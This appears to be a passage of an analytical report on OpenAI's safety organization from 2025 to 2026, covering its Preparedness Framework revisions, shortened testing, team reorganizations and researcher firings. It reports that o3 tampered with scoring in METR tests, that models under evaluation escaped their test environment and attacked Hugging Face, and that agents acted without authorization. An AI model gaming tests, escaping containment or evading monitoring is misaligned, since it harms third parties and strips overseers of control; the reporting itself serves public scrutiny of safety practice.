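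On February 3, 2026, Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from an AI safety team at Anthropic as head of Preparedness, Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said OpenAI was working on extremely powerful models that would need strong safeguards. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was "not much time" to do the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* noted that OpenAI had recently rated a new coding model "high" for cybersecurity risk, so Scandinaro would be dealing with a risk that the company's own tests had already detected.

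The salary and the choice of an outsider from a rival known for safety work suggest that OpenAI took the job seriously by early 2026. They also suggest that the spring 2025 arrangement had not been enough, since companies don't usually pay that much to recreate a post they can do without. OpenAI changed the arrangement again after Scandinaro arrived, and by August it had given biological and cyber risk to separate owners.

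### What the April 2025 framework changed

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on April 15, shortly after Obsolete asked the company about Candela. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for safeguards and clearer guidance on how it evaluates and governs risk.

As in 2023, the advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. The 2025 version is only more explicit that leadership's powers include "accepting any residual risks", meaning the risks that remain after safeguards are in place.

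The larger changes concern who informs the decision. The 2023 version committed OpenAI to a dedicated Preparedness team "on the ground". This team was to test models, keep a running scorecard of risks, look for dangers nobody had listed, and report to the board every month. It could also ask for an urgent review if a severe risk developed quickly. The 2025 version includes neither the team nor the monthly report. Instead, testers compile a Capabilities Report on each model and submit it to the advisory group, which oversees the process together with the head of the safety organization.

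Less information also reaches the board automatically. Under the 2023 rules, directors were to receive the documents "without needing to proactively ask", and leadership was to consult them when it appointed the advisory group. OpenAI dropped both provisions. The Safety and Security Committee now has "visibility into processes" and can require reports from leadership when it needs them. Two months earlier, in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) had said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. That is a strong power, but directors who have to request reports must first suspect a problem.

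The new rules gave the advisory group discretion. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower, and was to check this by rerunning the same tests with the model's safeguards in place. The company now called that method flawed, with good reason, because a model that refuses every dangerous request in a standard test may still comply when a user finds a way around its refusals. Under the new rules, OpenAI can release a model with "high" capabilities if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The advisory group assesses each safeguard separately and judges whether they meet that standard. This is probably a better way to find out whether a safeguard works, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a score against a fixed limit.

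OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another company released a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own protections stronger than the rival's, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Steven Adler had described much the same reasoning in OpenAI's decisions about content policy. The conditions are meant to keep companies from loosening their rules in turn, but OpenAI's own employees would judge whether it had met them.

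Other commitments became weaker or more conditional:

- In 2023 OpenAI said that qualified outsiders would audit its evaluations. In 2025 it said it would use outside evaluators if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing and if they were available.
- It had planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to see how its procedures held up against the pressures of its business and culture. It now gave these a lower priority in favor of continuous testing of its safeguards.
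- It stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to product policies. Nuclear and radiological risks moved to a list of subjects for further research.

Some changes strengthened the framework. Employees could now request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and OpenAI said it would investigate reported breaches of the framework. It also described for the first time the evidence it would want to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm by itself. Adler said he was "overall happy" to see the update, but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained for dangerous tasks.

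Candela's departure and the revision together weakened the position of any future head of Preparedness. Mądry's team could report to the board every month, but under the April 2025 rules his successors would have to rely on the advisory group to pass on their findings.

### Testing time, from GPT-4 to o3

Reports from 2024 and 2025 suggest that OpenAI cut its safety testing from months to days. Testing time probably did shrink, but the reported times do not all cover the same work.

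The fullest account concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness tests, according to a July 2024 Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal. Leadership had set the launch date, and three people said safety staff felt pressed to hurry to meet it. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

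A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, although the schedule had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in the future.

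The fallback was a sensible way to protect the testers from deadline pressure, because OpenAI could have kept its launch date even after a bad result. But the plan could only help if a week was long enough for the tests to find the problem and for the advisory group to recognize it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing had become shorter still. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. These people, who included staff and outside testers, said they had recently had only days to evaluate new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that they sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes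 AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), the company wanted to stay ahead of rivals such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which let anyone download its models.

| Model | Reported period | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Time available for evaluations before release, according to the Financial Times's sources (City AM) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week | The Preparedness team's tests for catastrophic risks (Sun Journal) |
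| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Nine days | Staff safety testing before launch, without a breakdown (Fortune) |
| New models, spring 2025 | Days, sometimes under a week | Time given to individual staff and outside testers (City AM) |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 15 days | METR's work on earlier versions of the models (OpenAI) |

The six months for GPT-4 and the one week for GPT-4o cover different work, so they don't show that OpenAI cut its testing by 96%. GPT-4 came out before the Preparedness team existed, so its six months can't have gone to that team's tests. The week for GPT-4o leaves out the rehearsals and the testing of the earlier version. The two figures for GPT-4o may differ because one covers more kinds of safety work, or because the sources counted differently. The safest comparison is between the time testers said they had in 2023 and in 2025, which fell from months to days.

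OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. When Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, an OpenAI spokesperson called the company's safety practices "really rigorous" and said it was not very fair to describe testing as reduced.

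The new Preparedness Framework describes how the automation was supposed to work. OpenAI wrote that its tests had to keep up because it could now improve and release models more often, as advances in reasoning gave models new abilities with less training. Every model within the framework's scope would go through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that use tasks to stand in for a dangerous ability. The company would decide in advance what score suggested a model might have crossed a threshold. If the model scored below that, the advisory group could conclude that nothing more was needed. If the group wanted more evidence, it could ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by human experts.

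This answers part of the criticism. A computer can run in hours a fixed set of questions that would take people weeks, and a model only slightly different from the last one may not need months of study. Automated testing helps less with dangers that nobody thought to include in the questions. A tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A tester with a week would presumably have missed them. Since the slower studies now required a request from the advisory group, finding such dangers depended heavily on whether the group would ask for one when the quick tests looked fine and a launch date was near.

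The assessment of o3 and o4-mini, the first models that OpenAI released under the new rules, shows that a short test by outsiders can find important problems but may understate what a model can do. METR had 15 days to test earlier versions of the models, and it caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one exercise, which involved making a piece of software run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for instance by altering the timer. But METR also wrote that it had worked in "a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that it expected higher performance to be possible with more effort, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR did not think that testing before release was enough by itself to manage the risks. OpenAI's advisory group concluded that neither model reached the "high" level in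 any category, which would have required stronger safeguards.

The Financial Times's sources had two other complaints that more testing time alone would not have fixed. They said OpenAI had carried out its promised tests of specially trained versions only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, an earlier and smaller model, included such a result for GPT-4o but none for the newer models. A former technical employee also objected that the company tested "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development, and then released a different version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If so, the practice is harmless, but confirming that would require testing the final model.

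On April 14, the day before the new framework appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Earlier that year, OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool for long web searches, weeks before publishing a report that called the tool a frontier model. In both cases, the public could not judge the testing at launch.

### The Model Behavior team joins post-training

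In an August 2025 memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the Model Behavior team would join Post Training, a much larger group that improves models after their initial training, and report to its head, Max Schwarzer. The team had about 14 researchers and worked on how the company's models interact with people, including ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI confirmed the change in September, according to *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by Ammon News. Joanne Jang, who had founded the team, left to start OAI Labs, a group inventing new ways for people to work with AI, TechBriefly (2025) reported.

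A chatbot can do harm through its manner, such as by flattering people or encouraging their delusions, so Model Behavior's work affected safety even though it was not a safety team in the way that Preparedness was. The move is a clear case of embedding, because it put the researchers under a manager who is also responsible for improving the model by other measures, and users may well prefer the flattering version. An undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, places the personality and behavior researchers in post-training, within a team called Personal AGI. It describes an interest in emotional intelligence and in models "uniquely tailored to each user", and says the researchers build their findings into ChatGPT and other products.

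## February to August 2026: OpenAI closes one team, merges safety into research and divides Preparedness

OpenAI's 2026 reorganization affected far more of its safety staff than its 2025 transfer of the Model Behavior team into Post Training, which gave about 14 researchers a new manager. OpenAI closed its mission alignment team early in 2026 and put its safety teams under a research executive in July. By August, Dylan Scandinaro, whom it had hired in February to lead Preparedness, no longer held that job. OpenAI presented the summer's changes as a way to give safety work more influence over its models, and that view has more merit than the headlines suggested.

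### The mission alignment team

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the company had closed the team and transferred its members elsewhere. About seven people had worked on the team under Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who came to OpenAI as an intern in 2017. Altman had announced on September 25, 2024, that Achiam would lead the new team, a month before Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness.

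OpenAI described Achiam's team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the impact of AI, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. Platformer likewise reported that the team's purpose was to promote the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The "alignment" in the team's name meant alignment between the company and that mission. Some outlets took it for an alignment research team, probably because of the name. The Next Web called it the successor to Superalignment, and Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* said that it seemed to be. OpenAI had other people for alignment research, including Mia Glaese, who was its head of alignment in July 2026, five months after Achiam's team closed.

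"Support function" probably understates the team's role. A company has some reason to make a team it closes sound minor, and Data Phoenix adds that the team also had to keep OpenAI's internal operations consistent with the mission. Brundage had said in 2024 that he was handing some of his projects to Achiam. He did not name them, but a team that took over readiness projects presumably did more than explain the mission. It was more like a small successor to AGI Readiness than to Superalignment. Its closure may have left some readiness work without a team for the second time in 16 months.

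An OpenAI spokesperson said that the members had moved to different roles doing similar work, but did not give their assignments. The company called the change a routine reorganization for a fast-moving company. The members had reported to a manager whose whole job was the mission, and now reported to managers with other jobs. This may not matter much for explaining the mission, since someone can write a staff briefing from any department, but it matters more for checking whether the company follows it. An employee who moves into a product group and keeps asking whether the group's plans fit the mission is now asking their own boss.

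Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist on February 11. He wrote that he would study "how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". He was to collaborate with Jason Pruet, a physicist at the company, but it was unclear whether he would have a team. OpenAI said the job included analysis to help institutions prepare, and Achiam called it a novel and experimental role, according to 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！* (2026), a Chinese report on his later departure. Brundage had advised on whether the world and OpenAI were ready for AGI, while the chief futurist's post, as Achiam and OpenAI described it, covered only the world's readiness.

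Achiam held the role for less than six months. In early July he announced on X that he was leaving OpenAI after almost nine years, with July 24 as his last day. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had joined the company to lead a team called Strategic Futures, so OpenAI again had a team working on the subject Achiam had covered. The two expected a short handover.

There is little sign that Achiam left in protest. Two months earlier, he had testified for OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit about a 2018 meeting at which he warned Musk that racing toward AGI would sacrifice safety. Musk called him a jackass, and colleagues gave Achiam a golden donkey to commemorate the exchange. His warning suggests that he cared about safety, and his testimony suggests that he still supported OpenAI in the spring of 2026. He may have had other reasons for leaving by July.

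### July: safety teams under a research executive

Days after Achiam's announcement, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too. Heidecke had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024. In 2025, he defended the company's shorter testing times. According to The Next Web, his work covered model alignment, reward systems that train a model against written rules, and the Preparedness evaluations. So even before the summer, a general head of safety was at least partly responsible for the catastrophic-risk tests.

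Until July, the safety teams reported to Heidecke. In a memo, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that those teams would now report to Glaese. She was already a vice president of research and head of alignment, and OpenAI expanded her role to cover both research and safety, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), which cited Wired. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical commentary on the merger. A worrying test result would therefore pass from Jain to Glaese to Chen, who runs the organization that trains the models.

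It is unclear whom Heidecke reported to before the merger, so it is hard to say how much independence the safety teams lost. If he already reported to Chen, the merger mainly added a layer between the head of safety and the chief research officer. If he reported to someone outside research, the change was much larger.

The Next Web described Glaese's post as newly created, but Weng had the same title, vice president of research and safety, when she resigned in November 2024. This suggests that OpenAI had treated research and safety as one executive's job before, though it doesn't prove that the two women had the same powers. The Next Web also counted the merger as the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organization under a research lead.

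Chen gave two connected reasons. The company was training models "at a much faster cadence", with much shorter release cycles, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". The Next Web reported that he also wanted safety staff to be involved sooner and to have more say over important decisions about models, products and launches. If a laboratory releases one large model a year, its safety staff can spend months examining the finished model before reporting its faults. If it releases models every few weeks, the next model is already in training when the report arrives, and someone has to make sure that the people training it have read the report.

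Gizmodo's generous reading was that a young industry is still finding out where in the process safety work belongs, and that a sensible test procedure can become an unnecessary bottleneck a year later. A less generous reading is that the talk of coordination was a cover for cutting safety procedures to ship products sooner. Gizmodo said there was no direct evidence for that, and there is none in Chen's words, though they do show that the pace of releases drove the reorganization. Chen took that pace as given and fitted the safety work to it, but OpenAI could also have set the pace to suit the safety work. This is mild and quite open product pressure. Whether it did any harm depends on whether the safety teams really gained the earlier involvement he promised them.

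Several other people with safety or ethics duties left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in the spring of 2025, left in July. Axios said only that she had previously led safety teams, so she may have given up the chair before she left. Chloé Bakalar, who had become head of ethics in August 2025, left within the year. Gizmodo also listed Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health and had left about a year after Brundage.

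These people did different jobs, and nobody has shown that they left for the same reason. But an organization that assesses risk relies on people who remember its past decisions and the reasons for them. OpenAI lost several such people within weeks of changing who their colleagues reported to. According to Axios, Wired described the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models as in the middle of a messy reorganization.

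### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness when the merger became public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, but no longer had one by mid-August. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and other outlets repeated the story. The story drew attention partly because OpenAI had recently disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

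On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told both Engadget and The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) included an apology for inaccurate information. The Next Web kept its article up and added a note at the top reporting the denial. In the note, the outlet admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing and said that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

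The Financial Times and OpenAI both say the work continues under senior people who each lead a subject, so their accounts agree on more than the word "disbanded" suggests. The Financial Times mentioned biology and cybersecurity among the subjects, and OpenAI added self-improvement. Scandinaro is no longer head of Preparedness, but nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says the subject leaders report to Jain, and nobody has contradicted this.

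The accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists. The Financial Times wrote that the work had gone to senior staff within existing teams, which would be a real case of embedding. According to OpenAI, the team still exists, and Engadget understood that only its leader had changed. If so, the subject leaders must already have been in place under Scandinaro. That is plausible, because they cover the three subjects that the April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks most closely. The team may have been divided by subject for some time, with a head who combined the work.

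OpenAI's statement names only subjects and one manager, which doesn't settle whether Preparedness is still a team. A team ordinarily has a leader, members who work on one another's problems, and something they produce together. If Jain's subject leaders still share staff and write a joint assessment of each model, OpenAI is right and the Financial Times overstated its story. If they work in separate groups and have only Jain in common, the Preparedness team is little more than a name. Organization charts from before and after July would probably be enough to show which is true.

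Whichever account is right, OpenAI seems to have followed its published rules, because its framework stopped requiring a dedicated Preparedness team in April 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI may have been bringing its organization into line with those looser rules, which it had adopted when few people were paying attention.

The reporting line had changed in any case. Preparedness had its own head from February, introduced by Altman, but from August the subject leaders reported to the head of safety, who reported to a vice president of research and safety. OpenAI had called Jain the interim head of safety systems in July, but in August the spokesperson called her "our head of safety". The company may have stopped looking for someone else, or the spokesperson may just have shortened her title.

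Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and now works on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better systems, which then do the same. The Next Web called this a narrower brief and, on most accounts, a harder one. Altman's advertisement for the Preparedness job had mentioned the safety of self-improving systems, so this was already part of what Scandinaro was hired to do. Scandinaro may be the unnamed leader for self-improvement in OpenAI's statement. If he asked for the change, it could be a sensible use of a scarce specialist as the subject was becoming urgent.

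It is still strange that the broader job ended so quickly. OpenAI had spent some money to fill it, yet less than six months after his appointment Scandinaro had moved to other work, and the company announced no successor. Like Mądry and Candela, he led Preparedness for under a year. Someone who holds a post for five months can barely see one major model through from early training to release, though a company can have good reasons for each such change.

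### The case for integration

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as a response to more capable models. He said the company's advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which cited the Financial Times.

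OpenAI had a separate Preparedness team when it hurried the testing of GPT-4o, but separation did not protect the testers from the schedule. Because they were separate, they got the model near the end, when they had few choices besides delaying the launch or accepting the result. Safety staff who take part from the beginning can object to a set of training data, or ask for a safeguard before the engineers have designed the product without it. Such changes are much easier to make early on than in the last week.

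Putting both functions under one executive could also help with resources. The Superalignment team had to ask other managers for computing power and mostly did not get it. Glaese controls, or at least has a large say over, both research and safety, so she can move researchers onto a safety problem without persuading another department. She was head of alignment before taking the job, so one could say that OpenAI gave an alignment researcher authority over more of its research as fairly as one could say, as the headlines did, that research absorbed safety.

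There is a case for dividing the work by subject. Testing whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen takes different expertise from testing whether it can break into a network, and the safeguards differ too. A central team has to employ specialists in both fields and will seldom have the best in either. Specialists who work near the engineers can also see how a model behaves from day to day. The Next Web observed that many security organizations have moved their analysts closer to the engineers for this reason and considered it an improvement.

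Over the previous year, OpenAI had similarly worked to bring its researchers and policy staff together, so that rules and standards would be ready before the technology they applied to, according to 智东西. Several researchers, including Boaz Barak, Noam Brown and Adrien Ecoffet, said they had taken part in policy work.

The best practical evidence for the new structure is that OpenAI slowed down its next model in early August, after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Critics had expected a divided organization to miss this kind of decision, but OpenAI made it within days of the supposed end of the Preparedness team. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and the tests may well have begun under Scandinaro. The finding was also about cybersecurity alone, where a specialist group should do well. The episode shows that OpenAI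 could still slow down for a danger it was measuring, but it is weaker evidence about dangers that don't fit within one subject.

Some people close to the company also thought reporters were reading too much into the departures. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI by August 2026, including Brad Lightcap, formerly the chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. Axios reported that the recent changes came from strategy more than from the usual turnover in AI. One of its sources described Brockman as building a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Another called the exits a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

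This explains the commercial departures fairly well, except that of Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, who stepped back because of illness. It is much less convincing for the safety departures. Selling more software to businesses does not require a new head of ethics, and Axios listed the safety exits separately, as a spate of departures from the safety and alignment teams. The sources probably were not thinking of safety staff. If they did mean to include Heidecke and Agarwal, their account is not very reassuring, because it would mean that OpenAI chose its safety leaders partly to suit a sales strategy.

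Before correcting its article, Engadget reported that OpenAI had also described the Preparedness change as part of a "streamlining process" ahead of its stock market listing, for which it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June. Integrating safety into research is meant to bring more safety work to engineers and may need more staff, whereas streamlining is meant to reduce the number of managers and separate projects. One reorganization can do both, but when the two aims conflict, a company about to sell its shares has strong reasons to prefer the leaner structure.

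### Who sees all the risks

The main objection to dividing Preparedness, as The Next Web put it, is that no single team now holds the whole picture. OpenAI can answer the simplest form of this objection, that no one sees both the biologists' findings and the security experts' findings. The subject leaders all report to Jain, who sees everything, and their results should also reach the Safety Advisory Group.

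Dividing Preparedness could leave dangerous combinations of capabilities untested. Suppose a new model is somewhat better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software and at running its own experiments. The leaders for cybersecurity and self-improvement each accurately report that it falls just below the threshold for concern. But a model that can break into other people's computers and use them to run experiments may be more dangerous than either report implies. In a single team, colleagues could discuss whether to test for the combination. With separate owners, nobody is responsible for that test unless Jain or the advisory group assigns it, and they are unlikely to do so if neither report mentions the combination.

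The escape that OpenAI disclosed that summer was both a control failure and a cybersecurity incident, because models under evaluation got out of a test environment and then attacked another company. It makes the example above less hypothetical, but it happened while OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness, so it can't be blamed on the division of the team.

Risks outside the three subjects raise the same difficulty. The 2023 Preparedness team had an explicit duty to look for catastrophic dangers that nobody had listed. OpenAI's spokesperson named no leader for that work or for nuclear and radiological risks. The spokesperson was giving a reporter a short reply rather than a full list of responsibilities, so somebody may have both jobs. Still, specialists mostly find what they are looking for, and the strongest reason for a general team was that it could look for dangers outside their specialties.

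The objection is also about accountability. The Next Web argued that under the old structure a named team was responsible for the decision about a dangerous model, and that regulators, reporters and staff could point to that team afterwards. But under both versions of the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. The team was responsible for the evidence, which matters nearly as much, because if OpenAI released a model that turned out to be dangerous, an investigator could ask one team what it had tested and what it had told the leadership.

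The Next Web also wrote that the decision now rested with unnamed people inside the teams that ship the product. OpenAI's reply weakens that claim, since it named Jain and placed the subject leaders under her. But the company identified her as the person in charge of this work only after the Financial Times reported the team's end. Outsiders also learned of both earlier changes in Preparedness's leadership late and mostly by accident.

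Critics of the July merger expected the reporting line above Jain to reduce the safety teams' leverage over launches. Chen would presumably reply that fewer products will need blocking if safety staff shape them from the start, and he may well be right. But early involvement can't remove every conflict. The hard ones will remain, where the model is nearly finished, the finding is ambiguous and a competitor has just released something better, and these now go to executives who are also responsible for producing the model.

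OpenAI could have had most of the benefits of integration without this if safety staff had worked among the engineers but reported to someone outside research. The usual objection is that people who report elsewhere lose access and stop being included. The isolation of the Superalignment team showed that this objection has some merit, but it is a stronger reason for putting alignment researchers under Glaese than for putting release assessment there. Researchers who want to change how models learn need the cooperation of the people who train them, while testers need access to the model, enough time, and a manager who loses nothing if the results are bad.

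The board's Safety and Security Committee remains outside that chain. It has had the power to delay a release over safety concerns since September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee, and no 2026 change is known to have altered this. But the framework no longer provides for a monthly report from the Preparedness staff, so the committee's members would have to know what to ask about. After July 2026, the only people below the chief executive who could see every risk were Jain and the executives above her in research.

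## August to December 2026: what OpenAI staff said about product pressure

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that models it was testing had left their restricted environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. Over the following months, current and former staff criticized OpenAI's handling of safety, several of them under their own names. The dates mostly rule out a connection between the incident and that summer's reorganization of the safety teams.

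### The order of events

OpenAI published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face breach on August 26. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the activity that led to the breach began in May. The main attack started on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. It did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until July 20. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

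The safety teams got their new reporting line in July, and the dispute over Preparedness concerns a change at the end of that month, so neither can explain any sign that staff missed in May or June. The merger and the attack both happened in July, but the fault lay in OpenAI's monitoring systems, which failed to alert the researchers running the test. A new vice president could hardly have caused that failure within days.

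If anything, the incident is weak evidence against the structure that OpenAI was about to replace. The evidence is weak because it is unclear whether Dylan Scandinaro, then head of Preparedness, or Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, was responsible for monitoring the test environment. OpenAI's published rules dealt mainly with what the company could release, and the model that led the attack was a prototype for internal use.

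OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the incident, but only for the week from July 7 to July 13. Their 91-page report therefore does not examine what happened in May and June, when someone might have stopped the activity early. It remains unclear whether staff missed the signs because a launch was keeping them busy, which would be product pressure, or because nobody was assigned to look for them.

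The attack may also have influenced the reorganization. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on July 20, and about ten days later, according to the Financial Times, it broke up the Preparedness team. A company that has just had such a failure might well change who is in charge of catastrophic risk. OpenAI has not given the attack as a reason, and Mark Chen cited faster releases in his memo about the merger.

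### Wired's investigation and the pauses in training

In August, Wired published *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI*, an investigation that covered the pressure to release products. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, called for a change in the company's culture. OpenAI's response included pausing training and reassigning staff.

A call for cultural change is vague, but it is harder to dismiss as a former employee's grievance when it comes from a named researcher still at the company. It also differs from the remedy OpenAI's executives had chosen that summer. Chen and Greg Brockman had presented the problem as poor coordination, which a company can address by changing who reports to whom. A new reporting line may not change much if the problem is what people feel free to delay.

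The pauses are better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than its executives' statements, because stopping a training run delays any product that depends on it. By early October the company had also canceled its latest model over safety problems found in testing and notified more than 100 institutions about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A company that cared only about its launch schedule would not have taken these steps, but OpenAI took them after a public failure, when the harm from carrying on had become obvious. Staff who complain of product pressure are mostly talking about the months before a failure, when a delay is expensive and nobody can yet show what harm it would prevent.

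### The firing of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR and studied how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Mikita Balesni worked on the same subject and on alignment tests. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

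OpenAI first said that the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. On October 9, OpenAI wrote on X that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

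Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their side the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. They had also heard rumors about a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

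Each of them also gave an individual explanation:

- Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, which meant talking to outsiders. According to the letter, he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
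- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to do so for recruiting, and when she no longer needed the access she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI has not said what information it believes the researchers mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke, or whether all three broke the same ones. It did not publicly connect the firings with METR, but it also has not published a reply to Korbak's account of what it told him.

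Korbak and Balesni do not deny talking to outsiders about sensitive matters, so the dispute is narrower than the headlines suggest. They say they were allowed to, and their wording is careful: Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies "as they then stood", and Balesni acted within the norms of the time. They also wrote that while the investigation was under way, the company was still developing its internal policies for it. OpenAI says the policies were clear. Comparing a dated copy of the rules with the messages would probably settle most of this. Wang's case depends on different evidence, mainly her request to the IT department and her report to the executive, and the company should have both.

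OpenAI may have a good case that it can't easily make in public. Employers seldom publish the evidence against people they fire, partly to protect them, and a company investigating a serious security failure has reason to be strict about who tells outsiders what. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI appointed him to talk to an outside investigator, then dismissed him for how he did it without giving him the reason in writing. That would make anyone else in such a job cautious, even if he had broken a rule.

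This affects the assessment of models whoever is right, because outside testers depend on employees to explain how a model was trained and which results look odd, much of it in informal conversation. On September 12, Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, but evaluators with such access could still learn little if staff are afraid to talk to them. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep the promise and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

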